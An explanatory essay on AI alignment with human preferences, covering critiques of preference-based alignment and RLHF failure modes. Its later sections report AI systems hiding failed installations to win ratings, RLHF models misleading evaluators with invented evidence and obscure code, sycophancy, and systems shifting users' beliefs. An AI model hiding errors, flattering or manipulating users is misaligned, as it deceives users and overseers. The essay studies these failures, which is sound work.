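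Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, tested whether people can correct a model's account of their preferences. Each participant made 20 choices, either between actions in moral dilemmas or between films. A language model had named ten qualities that might explain such choices, including privacy for the dilemmas and emotional depth for the films. A preference model restricted to these qualities predicted other choices more accurately than one restricted to ten random dimensions, by 8.1 percentage points for the dilemmas and 6.8 for the films.

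Some participants also saw what the model inferred from each choice and could confirm or remove each inference. This raised accuracy by a further 4.5 points for the dilemmas. It made no significant difference for the films (−0.7 points), yet participants clearly preferred the summaries of their tastes that included their corrections. People can therefore prefer an account of their reasons that predicts their choices no better than the alternative. A developer who asks the public to approve a principle should also have people judge new responses without seeing the principle, then check whether a model that applies it gives the same judgments.

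## What a preference cannot state

Even if annotators answered carefully, the data showed how strongly each preferred one response to another, and nobody disputed how to combine the answers, a developer would still have to decide whether an AI system should aim to satisfy preferences at all.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that it should not. They call the view they reject "preferentist" and attribute four theses to it:

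1. People act, approximately, so as to satisfy their preferences as fully as possible, and a utility or reward function can represent those preferences.
2. A rational agent maximises expected utility, and developers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
3. To be aligned with one person, an AI system should satisfy that person's preferences as fully as possible.
4. To be aligned with many people, it should satisfy their combined preferences as fully as possible.

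Someone can hold one of these theses without the others, but most alignment methods assume at least two. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) still describes the preferentist approach as dominant.

### The reasons behind a preference

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues dispute the first thesis partly on the familiar ground that people make systematic errors, but they also doubt that a reward function has the right form. A standard reward function scores each step using only the current state and action. Whether handing someone $20 keeps a promise depends on what was said earlier, so the function can reward promise-keeping only if the state description includes the promise.

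A deeper objection is that a preference does not include a reason, whether "preference" means a disposition to choose something, a liking for it or a considered judgment in its favour. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Full-Stack Alignment* that a person who puts career before relationships looks the same in the data whether the cause is ambition or pressure from others. In their political example, one group ranks free speech above content moderation because open debate helps people find the truth, while another ranks moderation higher because it protects human dignity. The two groups could argue about these reasons, but the rankings alone make their dispute look like a difference in taste.

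A defender of the first thesis can treat reasons as inputs to a reward function, which could score a response for honesty and helpfulness and then combine the scores. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that such concepts aren't simple features. To judge whether an action was helpful, we have to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action brought them closer to doing it. This is a good argument against a short list of hand-picked features, but a weaker one against a large neural network, which can compute complicated features. The difficulty with a network is that choices alone don't show which concept it should learn.

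### Two careers and a small raise

Combining scores also assumes that a person can always weigh one value against another. Decision theorists call this assumption completeness, meaning that for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. The philosophers Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang developed different forms of a well-known argument against it, the small-improvement argument, which uses a choice of career as an example.

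Suppose a woman has to choose between law ($L$) and music ($M$), and after long thought prefers neither. Now the law firm offers slightly more money ($L^+$). She prefers $L^+$ to $L$, of course. If she had been indifferent between law and music, the raise would settle the matter, because

$$L^+ \succ L \;\text{ and }\; L \sim M \quad\text{imply}\quad L^+ \succ M$$

where $\succ$ means "is preferred to" and $\sim$ means indifference. But she still doesn't prefer law. So she was not indifferent, and she has what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call a preferential gap.

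No single utility function can represent her lack of preference between law and music if it persists when the law job pays more. If $u(L) = u(M)$, then $u(L^+) > u(M)$, which wrongly implies that she prefers the better-paid law job to music. Giving law or music the higher number implies that she already had a preference. A set of utility functions works better. Suppose law scores 5 for security and 3 for self-expression, law with the raise scores 5.4 and 3, and music scores 3 and 5. Her weight for security is a range from 0.3 to 0.7, with no exact value.

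| Weight on security | Law | Law with the raise | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.60 | 3.72 | 4.40 |
| 0.5 | 4.00 | 4.20 | 4.00 |
| 0.7 | 4.40 | 4.68 | 3.60 |

If we say she prefers one option to another only when it wins at every weight in the range, she prefers the raise to no raise but has no preference between music and either law job. But if law's security score rose above about 7.7, law would win at every weight, and she would prefer it to music.

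A forced choice hides all this. Suppose that when pressed she picks music half the time against either law job, but picks the better-paid law job over the other 95% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices gives scores of about 0.66 to law with the raise, 0 to music and −0.66 to law without it. These scores imply that she prefers law with the raise to music, and music to law without it, each with odds of about two to one, though she has neither preference. Policy training could then turn the first preference into a near-certain recommendation of the better-paid law job, as it did with the drafted letter in the deposit example.

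The poor fit suggests a gap in her ranking but doesn't prove one. Someone who has a complete ranking every morning, but whose view of music changes with her mood, would give the same answers. An option to abstain helps only if it separates "I can't compare these" from "I don't mind".

### Ignorance or vagueness

Some philosophers, among them Donald Regan, hold that apparent gaps reflect ignorance. On their view, one career is better for her or the two are equal, but she can't tell which. A small raise doesn't settle her choice because the careers might differ by far more than that. This is plausible for careers, whose results nobody can foresee. But in the standard theory, a person maximises expected utility, so she compares her expectations, however uncertain they are. If the expected values are equal, the smallest raise gives her a preference, and if they aren't, she already has one. So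 ignorance explains her hesitation only if she is also unsure what her own expectations are.

Chang answers with cases that leave little to be ignorant about. A person who has just tasted a cup of coffee and a cup of tea may find neither better, and making the tea slightly more fragrant may not change her mind. It would be odd to insist that she has overlooked a fact about which one she likes more.

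John Broome argues instead that "better" is vague, as "bald" is. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and law may be neither clearly better than music nor clearly not better. On this view, each row of the table gives a complete ranking and is one acceptable way to make "better" precise, but no row is the only right one.

Whether Broome is right matters a great deal for deciding if completeness is true, and less for a developer. In either case, a single utility function misrepresents the woman choosing between the two careers, and a range of weights represents her well. But if she hesitates because she lacks information about the careers, an assistant should help her find it, and her hesitation should shrink as she learns. If she still hesitates once she knows what she could reasonably find out, more research won't settle the choice.

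Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people readily trade off values when they buy groceries, plan a trip or want help with mathematics, and that a single reward can work in such narrow settings. They also cite experiments that have found incomplete preferences in real people, so the remaining question is how often requests to a general-purpose chatbot involve such preferences.

### Must a rational agent fill the gaps?

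The second thesis suggests the reply that, even if the woman has a gap, she ought to close it because someone could exploit her. She could swap the better-paid law offer for a place at a music college, since she prefers neither, and then swap that place for the ordinary law job for the same reason. She would end up with her original offer minus the raise. A series of acceptable trades that ends in a certain loss is called a money pump.

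Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer with a rule from work by Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen that forbids accepting an option worse than one already turned down. After giving up $L^+$, she may keep music but must refuse $L$. The rule blocks the pump, but it makes her choice depend on her history. Another woman with the same music place, who was never offered the raise, could accept $L$ without fault. Johan Gustafsson's defence of completeness relies on the principle that only the options still ahead should matter, which rules out this dependence on history.

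The principle is attractive for someone whose preferences are complete, because she has no need to consider the past. It is less compelling for someone with a gap in her preferences, who has a good reason to remember what she gave up. Even a successful money-pump argument would show only that she should rank the careers, not which ranking she should have, so a system that learns from her choices would have to invent one.

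Two further objections concern AI systems more than people. Many utility functions would take an impractical amount of computation to maximise exactly. We can also predict almost nothing about a system from the claim that it maximises some utility function, because even a system that does nothing fits that description. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that gaps in their preferences might make AI systems safer. A system that compares outcomes within a task, but not across tasks, would have no consistent reason to steer its user towards giving it easier tasks. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build such gaps into AI systems at scale.

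### What a choice can stand for

Expected utility theory also provides no test for which preferences deserve to be satisfied. That question raises the hardest cases for the third thesis, as three requests to an assistant illustrate. A man who is trying to quit smoking asks it at midnight to order cigarettes. An office worker asks for a false anonymous complaint that will ruin a rival's promotion. A woman raised in deep poverty asks how to run the house on her husband's small allowance and says she has no wish for a job.

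Each request could stand for several things, and these recommend different replies.

| Meaning given to the request | Smoker | Spiteful colleague | Woman raised in poverty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentary want | Order the cigarettes | Write the complaint | Give budgeting advice |
| Informed preference | Probably don't order, though some informed people smoke | Unclear, since knowledge needn't make him kinder | Unclear, since she may learn of a job and still feel it isn't for her |
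| Interest | Help him quit, but respect his control of his life | Possibly write it, if he would get the post | Mention training and paid work |
| Moral judgment | Order, if he thinks adults may take their own risks | Refuse, if he thinks lying is wrong | Give budgeting advice, if she thinks wives shouldn't earn |
| View about what others should get | He may favour high tobacco taxes for everyone | He wants the rival to have nothing | She may want schooling and a job for her daughter |

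Gabriel (2020) works through a similar list in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, from literal instructions to moral values, and finds a problem with each target. Preferences inferred from behaviour include the smoker's craving. Informed preferences, meaning what someone would want if he knew the facts and reasoned well, exclude mistakes but can still include bad aims. Gabriel cites David Hume's view that someone who has full information and reasons soundly could still have any goal, including harming himself or others. Some philosophers answer that reason rules out worthless goals, such as spending one's life counting blades of grass, but they disagree about which goals it rules out.

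Interests are a better target than preferences when people want something that harms them, and people agree more about health, education and friendship than about what reason requires. But an act may serve the interests of a person or a society and still be wrong, as with stealing or punishing an innocent scapegoat. Gabriel therefore favours moral principles that give each of the other targets a role. John Stuart Mill's harm principle, for example, lets people act as they wish unless they harm someone else. It would allow the smoker's order and rule out the false complaint.

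### Preferences about other people

Spite is an extreme form of a common kind of preference, one about what other people get. Ronald Dworkin called these external preferences and distinguished them from personal preferences, which are about what one gets oneself. Suppose 30 of a chatbot's 100 users want advice on fertility treatment for same-sex couples, 50 have no use for the advice and think nobody should receive it, and 20 don't care. If we count only personal preferences, 30 users are in favour of giving the advice and nobody is against. If we count external preferences too, refusing wins by 50 to 30. A pairwise comparison doesn't distinguish the two kinds of preference, because an annotator who marks the advice as the worse response may mean either that it is no use to her or that nobody should have it.

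We can't simply discard external preferences, since they include a parent's concern for a child and a citizen's support for equal rights. John Harsanyi, who argued for adding up individual utilities, excluded only preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. This is a moral filter, and applying it requires knowing the motive behind a preference.

### Preferences adapted to deprivation

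The woman in the third case harms nobody and may be sincerely content. Gabriel, drawing on Amartya Sen, points out that people who have had few opportunities can come to accept having little. A system that satisfies people's preferences would then give the least to those who have learned to ask for the least, while appearing to serve everyone equally.

It is hard to say which adaptations are suspect. A runner who loses a leg and takes up chess has also fitted his desires to what he can have, and we would usually admire him for it. Jon Elster compared the suspect kind to the fox that decides the grapes are sour. He distinguished the two by how the desires change, which happens without the fox noticing but is deliberate in the runner's case. Martha Nussbaum instead asks whether people lack basic capabilities such as health, education and control over their surroundings. A record of choices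 contains neither the personal history needed for Elster's test nor the theory of what people need that Nussbaum's requires.

Both tests could also be used to justify a chatbot telling poor women that they don't know what they want. A more modest response is to answer the question about the allowance and mention that a local college offers paid training. This adds an option without overruling her. But a developer who builds in such suggestions has still decided that some people's contentment should be questioned.

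### Norms for an assistant's role

Because no single meaning of "preference" works in every case, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should instead meet the standards of its role, as we expect a doctor or an accountant to. They suggest that a good general-purpose assistant admits uncertainty about what the user wants, informs the user about hard choices, such as between law and music, but leaves the decision to them, respects the values behind a request, and refuses to harm others directly.

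They argue that developers already do something like this under another name. When annotators judge which response is more helpful or less harmful, they are applying a standard for assistants and usually aren't saying what they want for themselves, so their preferences are evidence about that standard. If that is right, the critique applies less to the training procedure than to how people describe it. The description still matters because, as Coyne argues, the annotators' role affects whom developers should recruit and how they should treat minority views.

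The proposal works well for the spiteful request, since no respectable account of an assistant's job includes forging complaints. The smoker's case is harder because people who agree on the assistant's role could still disagree about what it should do. A good assistant might remind him of his plan and then place the order, or it might refuse because he asked it to last week. Roles can also be unjust. Many societies once expected a good secretary to cover for her employer, so someone has to judge the standard as well as apply it.

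### Agreement among people with different values

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace the fourth thesis with standards negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system. They reject the thesis partly because combined answers may not measure what matters. If most users say they would enjoy a model that reproduces copyrighted stories, the total measures their expected enjoyment, but not whether authors are entitled to object. Under a contractualist approach, named after theories that ground morality in principles people could accept, authors might have a veto because they could reasonably reject the practice.

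They also argue that no developer could or would build a machine to serve all of humanity impartially, because the calculation would be far too large and companies answer to investors and governments. People with opposed values can more easily agree on a limited set of rules than on a scale that ranks every outcome. Where a system hardly affects outsiders, people need not agree at all and each group can use its own rules. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) make a related argument in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* that an assistant must answer to the competing claims of users, developers and society, under principles that result from fair deliberation.

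Gabriel's earlier paper describes three ways to look for such principles. One is to find rules that people already accept for different reasons, as many religions and philosophies support human rights. Another is John Rawls's veil of ignorance, in which people imagine choosing rules without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel thinks people in that position would probably insist on safety and might oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. A third is voting and public discussion. Each has a known weakness. For instance, Gabriel notes that published codes of AI ethics share words such as "fairness", but their signatories dispute what those words mean, and that companies wrote the largest share of the codes.

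Real negotiations also reflect bargaining power. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) raises a second problem, that negotiators with harmful values can reach an agreement that endorses those values. The paper therefore proposes an objective minimum that no agreement may override, and accepts that this would rule out a vast range of actual preferences. But people also disagree about where that minimum lies.

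Since few people can take part in real negotiations, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would often rely on rules that people would hypothetically accept. To predict those rules, a developer has to infer what people would say under conditions that never occur. Informed preferences require the same kind of inference.

### Asking for values instead of choices

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried to elicit people's reasons directly. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria for choosing that are more than means to an end. For example, someone choosing a restaurant to catch up with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for a close conversation, but only the second criterion is one of her values.

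A chatbot built on GPT-4 interviewed each participant and wrote a "values card", a list of what the person pays attention to when acting on a value. The cards distinguish values that share a name. "Honesty" became three cards, one about matching claims to the evidence, one about avoiding misunderstanding and one about being true to oneself.

The researchers tested the method on 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and politics. Each picked one of three prompts, from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son wouldn't do his homework, or someone asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used. After the interview, participants read stories in which a fictional person moved from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. When most said yes, the researchers drew an arrow between the two values. The resulting graph, which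 they call a moral graph, had 85 values and 100 arrows. They ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages, so a value gains more from being chosen over a highly ranked value than over a low-ranked one.

The process took a median of 15 minutes. Of the participants, 97% ended up with a card, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought their value had a fair place in the graph. They rated the process above the Polis method that Anthropic had used for its public constitution on every relevant question. "Informed Autonomy", the most common value among the 60 participants who had had an abortion or considered one, rose in the ranking as the researchers added more participants' judgments, but it fell slightly when ranked by a simple count of votes.

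These results are better evidence that people accept the process than that it finds wiser values. GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each move look like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much a convincing story can sway people. A fair test would show some participants the same two values in the opposite order. The graph contained only one small cycle, which they present as a sign of coherence. But the graph would also have few cycles, whatever people thought, if the model tended to propose moves in one direction and people tended to go along with them.

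The prompts also made agreement easier. People who disagree about whether abortion is wrong may still agree that a frightened girl needs someone to listen, but a developer couldn't learn from that whether the chatbot should help her find a clinic. Participants judged cards written for other prompts wise for their own prompt about as often as cards written for it (38.3% and 38.2%). The researchers take this as evidence that values carry over to new situations, but the cards may be too general to fit one situation better than another.

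The study did not train a model on the graph, so it doesn't show that a chatbot would behave better. High approval doesn't show this either, because people can like an account of their values that predicts their choices no better, as participants in the study by Wojtowicz and colleagues did with films. Edelman worked on both papers, and he and his co-authors describe the wider family of such methods in *Full-Stack Alignment* as "still mostly theoretical".

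### The case for idealized preferences

A preference theorist can reply that these objections apply only to crude accounts of preference, and that better accounts can meet them. Rewards could express promises if they depended on the whole history, and a set of utility functions could represent a gap that a single function can't. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) makes the general point that a reward function can encode any desired behaviour if it can depend on the past, and so could in principle serve any of Gabriel's targets. The smoker's true preference is then what he would want with a clear head, and the woman's is what she would want if she had grown up with real opportunities. Even role norms and agreements might be preferences that people would hold, after enough reflection, about how assistants should behave.

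This reply is right about what the mathematics can represent. Edelman and colleagues object that the difficulty now lies in defining "idealized". Someone has to decide how much information counts as full information and which conditions, such as addiction, disqualify a choice, and these decisions can't be derived from the concept of a preference. If the idealization adds only facts and consistency, the spiteful colleague remains spiteful. If it also adds goodwill and a fair upbringing, it excludes spite, but only because someone has already decided that goodwill is better. The conditions then determine more of the answer than the preferences do.

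The theorist could let people set the conditions themselves. Many smokers want not to want cigarettes, a kind of desire about a desire that Harry Frankfurt described in 1971. Similarly, the man could tell his assistant in advance to ignore late-night orders. This works well when a person rejects his own desire, but it fails if he endorses his spite. The woman may also endorse her modest hopes, since the upbringing that shaped them also shaped how she judges them.

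### Learning what someone would want

Even with the conditions settled, a developer has to learn the idealized preference from people who aren't in those conditions. Suppose that when the assistant offers cigarettes, the smoker orders them on 80% of nights and 20% of mornings. Under the Bradley–Terry model with $\beta = 1$, the utility of ordering is 1.39 units higher than that of not ordering at night, and 1.39 lower in the morning. One explanation is that his real preference is against smoking, by 1.39 units, and craving adds 2.77 to the utility of ordering at night. Another is that his real preference is for smoking, by 1.39 units, and guilt subtracts 2.77 in the morning. Both explanations fit the data perfectly, and observing him on more nights and mornings won't separate them. The data measure only the difference between the two states, so the developer has to decide which state counts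 as clear-headed. This is a small instance of Armstrong and Mindermann's result that behaviour alone can't separate what people want from how they err.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope to narrow the choice by assuming resource rationality, the idea that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. A system would then give more weight to decisions people made after longer thought. This assumption is reasonable for a hurried purchase but helps less with the smoker, who may have spent all evening deliberating.

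Edelman and colleagues point out that there are endless possible comparisons, so a developer has to know what to look for when choosing which ones to ask about. To find out whether someone values integrity, for example, we might ask about telling a painful truth or keeping a promise under pressure, but we would think of those cases only if we already understood integrity.

Some idealizations can still be tested, because a developer can create the conditions they assume. A developer can predict which of two phone contracts a user would choose if she understood the fees, then explain the fees and see what she picks. This test is impossible when the conditions can't be created. Nobody can give the woman a different childhood and ask her again, for example. A developer could study women who left similar poverty and later took jobs, but those women may have wanted different things from the start,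 and their new circumstances will have shaped their preferences too.

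## Preferences formed in ignorance or changed by the system

Annotators can reward the wrong behaviour for two different reasons. An annotator may be unable to see what the system did, in which case more information would change her verdict. Or the system may have changed what she wants, so that even when she knows every fact, she can approve of a result she would have objected to a month earlier.

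### When hiding an error pays

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what happens when the annotator sees only part of what the system does, such as a log of its actions. Users who rated ChatGPT's answers after it had searched the web were in this position, because they had not seen the pages it read. In the analysis, the annotator forms a belief about what probably happened and judges by the value she expects:

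$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B\big(s' \mid o(s)\big)\, G(s')$$

Here $s$ is what happened, $o(s)$ is what she saw, $B$ is the probability she gives to each possible course of events, and $G$ is the true value of that course of events. Standard RLHF learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ and trains the policy to maximise it.

In a variant of their main example, an assistant tries to install a program and fails. It can repair the installation, which leaves a long log of errors and retries, or suppress the error message and stop, which leaves a short log. The user values a working program with a short log at 10, a working program with a long log at 6, and a hidden failure at −5. Installations that work the first time also leave a short log, so a user who sees one believes there is a 90% chance that the installation worked.

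| What the assistant does | What the user sees | True value | Value judged by the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the installation | Long log | 6 | 6 |
| Hides the error | Short log | −5 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5 |

Hiding the error earns 2.5 more than fixing it. Fixing it earns more only if the user thinks there is more than a 27% chance that a short log hides a failure.

But suspicion can also make training favour the worse output. Suppose the installation works the first time, and a short log saying so is worth 10 to the user. A detailed report proving that it worked is worth 8, because it wastes some of her time. If she thinks half of all short logs hide a failure, she values the short log at only 2.5 and the report at 8, so training favours the report.

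Lang and colleagues call the first behaviour deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They prove that if the same events always look the same to the annotator, a policy that looks best but is not must show at least one of these behaviours, compared with a truly best policy that looks worse. A policy's apparent value equals its true value plus the annotator's average overestimate minus the average underestimate. Moving from the best policy to the best-looking one raises the apparent value and lowers the true value, so the overestimate must grow or the underestimate must shrink. This holds whether or not the system intends to deceive, and it also applies to DPO.

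A developer who knows what annotators believe can partly correct for those beliefs. In the example, the user's judgment of 8.5 combines 90% of the value of a clean success with 10% of the value of a hidden failure. Values of 10 and −5 fit this judgment, but so do 8 and 13, which would make a hidden failure the best result. Lang and colleagues tried the correction in four small simulations. It found the best policy in three of them, while standard RLHF found it in none, though they attributed one of the three successes to luck. Real annotators' beliefs also differ from person to person, and a developer would have to estimate them.

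### More convincing without being more correct

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in real people. They used 7-billion-parameter models, now several generations old. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. They recruited 35 people to decide within three minutes which of two answers was right, and ten students, who could run their own tests, to decide within ten minutes whether a program worked.

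| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, from judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, from Chatbot Arena choices | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, from two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the first reward, evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing. Carelessness does not explain the rise, since they spent at least as much time on the trained models' outputs. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less often. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to check by reading. One of its programs passed every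 test that an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests.

The conditions made checking difficult, since nobody can properly read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) in three minutes. For programming, the researchers imitated hasty evaluation by rewarding programs that passed the two easiest tests. When they rewarded actual correctness instead, the models got better at the tasks, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem is what training rewards rather than reinforcement learning itself.

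*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later found a similar combination. RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction score by 48%, to more than 80%. On one of the paper's benchmarks, four types of misleading language also became much more common: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to mislead). These results don't show that the misleading language caused the higher scores, since RLHF may also have improved the responses in other ways.

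### Agreement with the user

The best-documented case is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of the truth. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed Anthropic's public preference dataset. According to the summary in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), they found annotators were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. Training a model to score well on such preferences sometimes made it less truthful.

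Policy training magnifies small differences in preference, so even a slight bias can have a large effect. If annotators choose the agreeing response 55% of the time when two responses are otherwise equally good, then with $\lambda = 0.1$, a policy that agreed half the time before training will agree 88% of the time afterwards.

Sycophancy comes only partly from annotators' ignorance. An annotator who shares the user's mistake would choose differently if she knew the facts, but one who enjoys being agreed with might not. The risk of sycophancy is greatest when users rate answers to their own questions.

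In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because the update had made the model so flattering that its answers were unreliable. In an account published the following month, the company partly blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Users who tried the update in small tests before its release had seemed to like it, so more ratings of the same kind would not have revealed the problem.

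*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* also lists several measurements from 2025. In one study, models complied with illogical medical requests in up to 100% of cases, though that is the worst result, not a typical one. Other studies found that models changed their position when users argued with them, which is weaker evidence because a good argument should sometimes change an answer. Models also supported either side in a moral conflict, depending on whose version they were given, which is more telling. However, tests of finished models don't show how much of this behaviour comes from preference training.

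### Preferences that the system can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives a formal account of the second failure. A person's reward function depends on her state $\theta$ (theta), which covers her beliefs and moods as well as her preferences, and the system's actions can change that state. If an interaction has $H$ steps, a developer could score it in at least three ways:

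$$U_{\text{present}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t), \qquad U_{\text{final}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(s_t,a_t), \qquad U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t)$$

The first scores each step by the person's preferences at that step, the second scores every step by her final preferences, and the third by her initial ones.

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories at each step. Before he believes them, he values seeing them at −100 and not seeing them at 10. Seeing them once makes him a believer, who values seeing them at 100 and not seeing them at −100. If the system stops showing them, he returns to his original state. Over three steps, the totals are:

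| Preferences used for scoring | Never show them | Always show them | What the system learns to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Convert Bob |
| Final | 30 | 300 | Convert Bob |
| Initial | 30 | −300 | Leave Bob alone |

Serving the initial preferences seems right for Bob but not for Diana, whose case has the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want to be nudged, but once she starts exercising, she is glad she did and wants more nudges. A system that serves her initial preferences leaves her on the sofa. If we think the trainer should nudge Diana but the other system should leave Bob alone, no rule that uses only these numbers can get both cases right.

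Diana, too, may have a right to be left alone, but that right is harder to defend for a pupil who finds poetry dull and would come to love it, because schools are partly meant to change what pupils care about.

A system that serves people's initial preferences can still influence them in harmful ways. If Bob starts as a believer, the system will keep him one, and will win him back if he begins to doubt. Derek, another of the paper's characters, wants to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial preference pushes him into poetry and keeps him there.

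Planning less far ahead helps in some cases. Over two steps, converting Bob scores 0 by present preferences and leaving him alone scores 20, so the system has no reason to convert him. With clickbait, a shorter horizon makes the problem worse, because the reward comes at once and the user loses trust only later. The paper compares eight objectives. The most cautious accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have. In the example, only doing nothing meets this condition, so the system leaves Bob alone but also gives Diana no help.

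The paper argues that standard RLHF is closest to serving final preferences, because annotators judge a response after reading it. If the response has persuaded them, their score reflects that. The comparison depends on simplifications, and a single reply will rarely change what an annotator values. The risk is greater when someone uses a companion chatbot for months and its developer trains it on that user's ratings.

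### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the view that any system people use often will influence their preferences, so developers should govern this influence instead of trying to eliminate it. They would have a system maximise its estimate of a person's well-being within five limits:

- It should not increase conflict between her short-term wants, goals, identity and values.
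- She should endorse the result when she looks back on it.
- The system should not move her preferences too far or too fast.
- It should not make factual errors behind her preferences worse.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The fourth limit can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's because it uses information that the reward numbers leave out. Conspiracy theories give Bob false beliefs, whereas a nudge to exercise doesn't give Diana any. But the limit covers only factual error, so a system could still change someone's values by selecting which true stories she sees. Relying on Bob's later judgment doesn't protect him either, because he endorses his conversion once it has happened.

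The third limit caps the total distance, summed over every step, between the person's expected preferences under the system's policy and those under a baseline. Even a small change therefore keeps adding to the total for as long as it lasts. A pupil whose tastes shift by 0.1 and stay there for 1,000 lessons adds ten times as much as one whose tastes shift by 1 for ten lessons and then revert. Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor as the baseline in education, so that changes a tutor would also bring about would not count towards the total.

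They present the proposal as a sketch, without experiments, and leave open how to measure preferences, where to set the limits and which baseline to use. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is wrong when someone's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination.

### Informed, assisted and delayed judgments

Giving annotators more time and information directly addresses the first failure. A user who opens the program in the installation example will see at once that it doesn't work. Wen and colleagues' result with true correctness as the reward also suggests that better judgments would help, but they consider untimed expert judgments too expensive for large-scale training. Lang and colleagues point to a compromise that mixes a few fully informed judgments with many cheap ones. Even with full access, an annotator may not be able to understand a log of thousands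 of lines.

In assisted evaluation, another AI system helps the annotator by criticising the response, writing tests, dividing the task into parts or arguing the other side. Wen and colleagues note that few studies have tried these methods on errors subtle enough to mislead people. The helper also needs training, and if its developer rewards criticism that annotators find convincing, the original problem returns. The annotator could instead ask the system being evaluated what it did, but nobody yet knows how to ensure that its answers reflect the information it has. A detector based on a model's internal activity is not yet a substitute. In Wen and colleagues' tests, such a detector almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but did little better than chance on the model trained with RLHF.

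The third remedy is to wait for the outcome. If the user rates the installation the next day, after trying the program, hiding the error no longer raises the rating. Outcomes are slow and noisy, though. Suppose a good letter recovers a tenant's deposit 60% of the time and a weaker one 45% of the time. A developer would need results from about 87 tenants with each letter before the expected difference reached two standard errors. Some failures also go unnoticed, as when a tenant gets half her deposit back and doesn't learn that she was owed all of it. *RLHS* (2025) proposes hindsight simulation, which replaces the real outcome with a simulated one. That would save time, but the judgments would then depend on the simulation's accuracy.

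Waiting can also make the second failure worse, because the person giving the judgment has already been changed by the system. If we ask Bob a month later, he is grateful. A developer could ask people both before and after the change, and treat conflicting answers as a warning. But Diana's answers would conflict as well as Bob's, and someone would still have to decide which of the two changes was legitimate.
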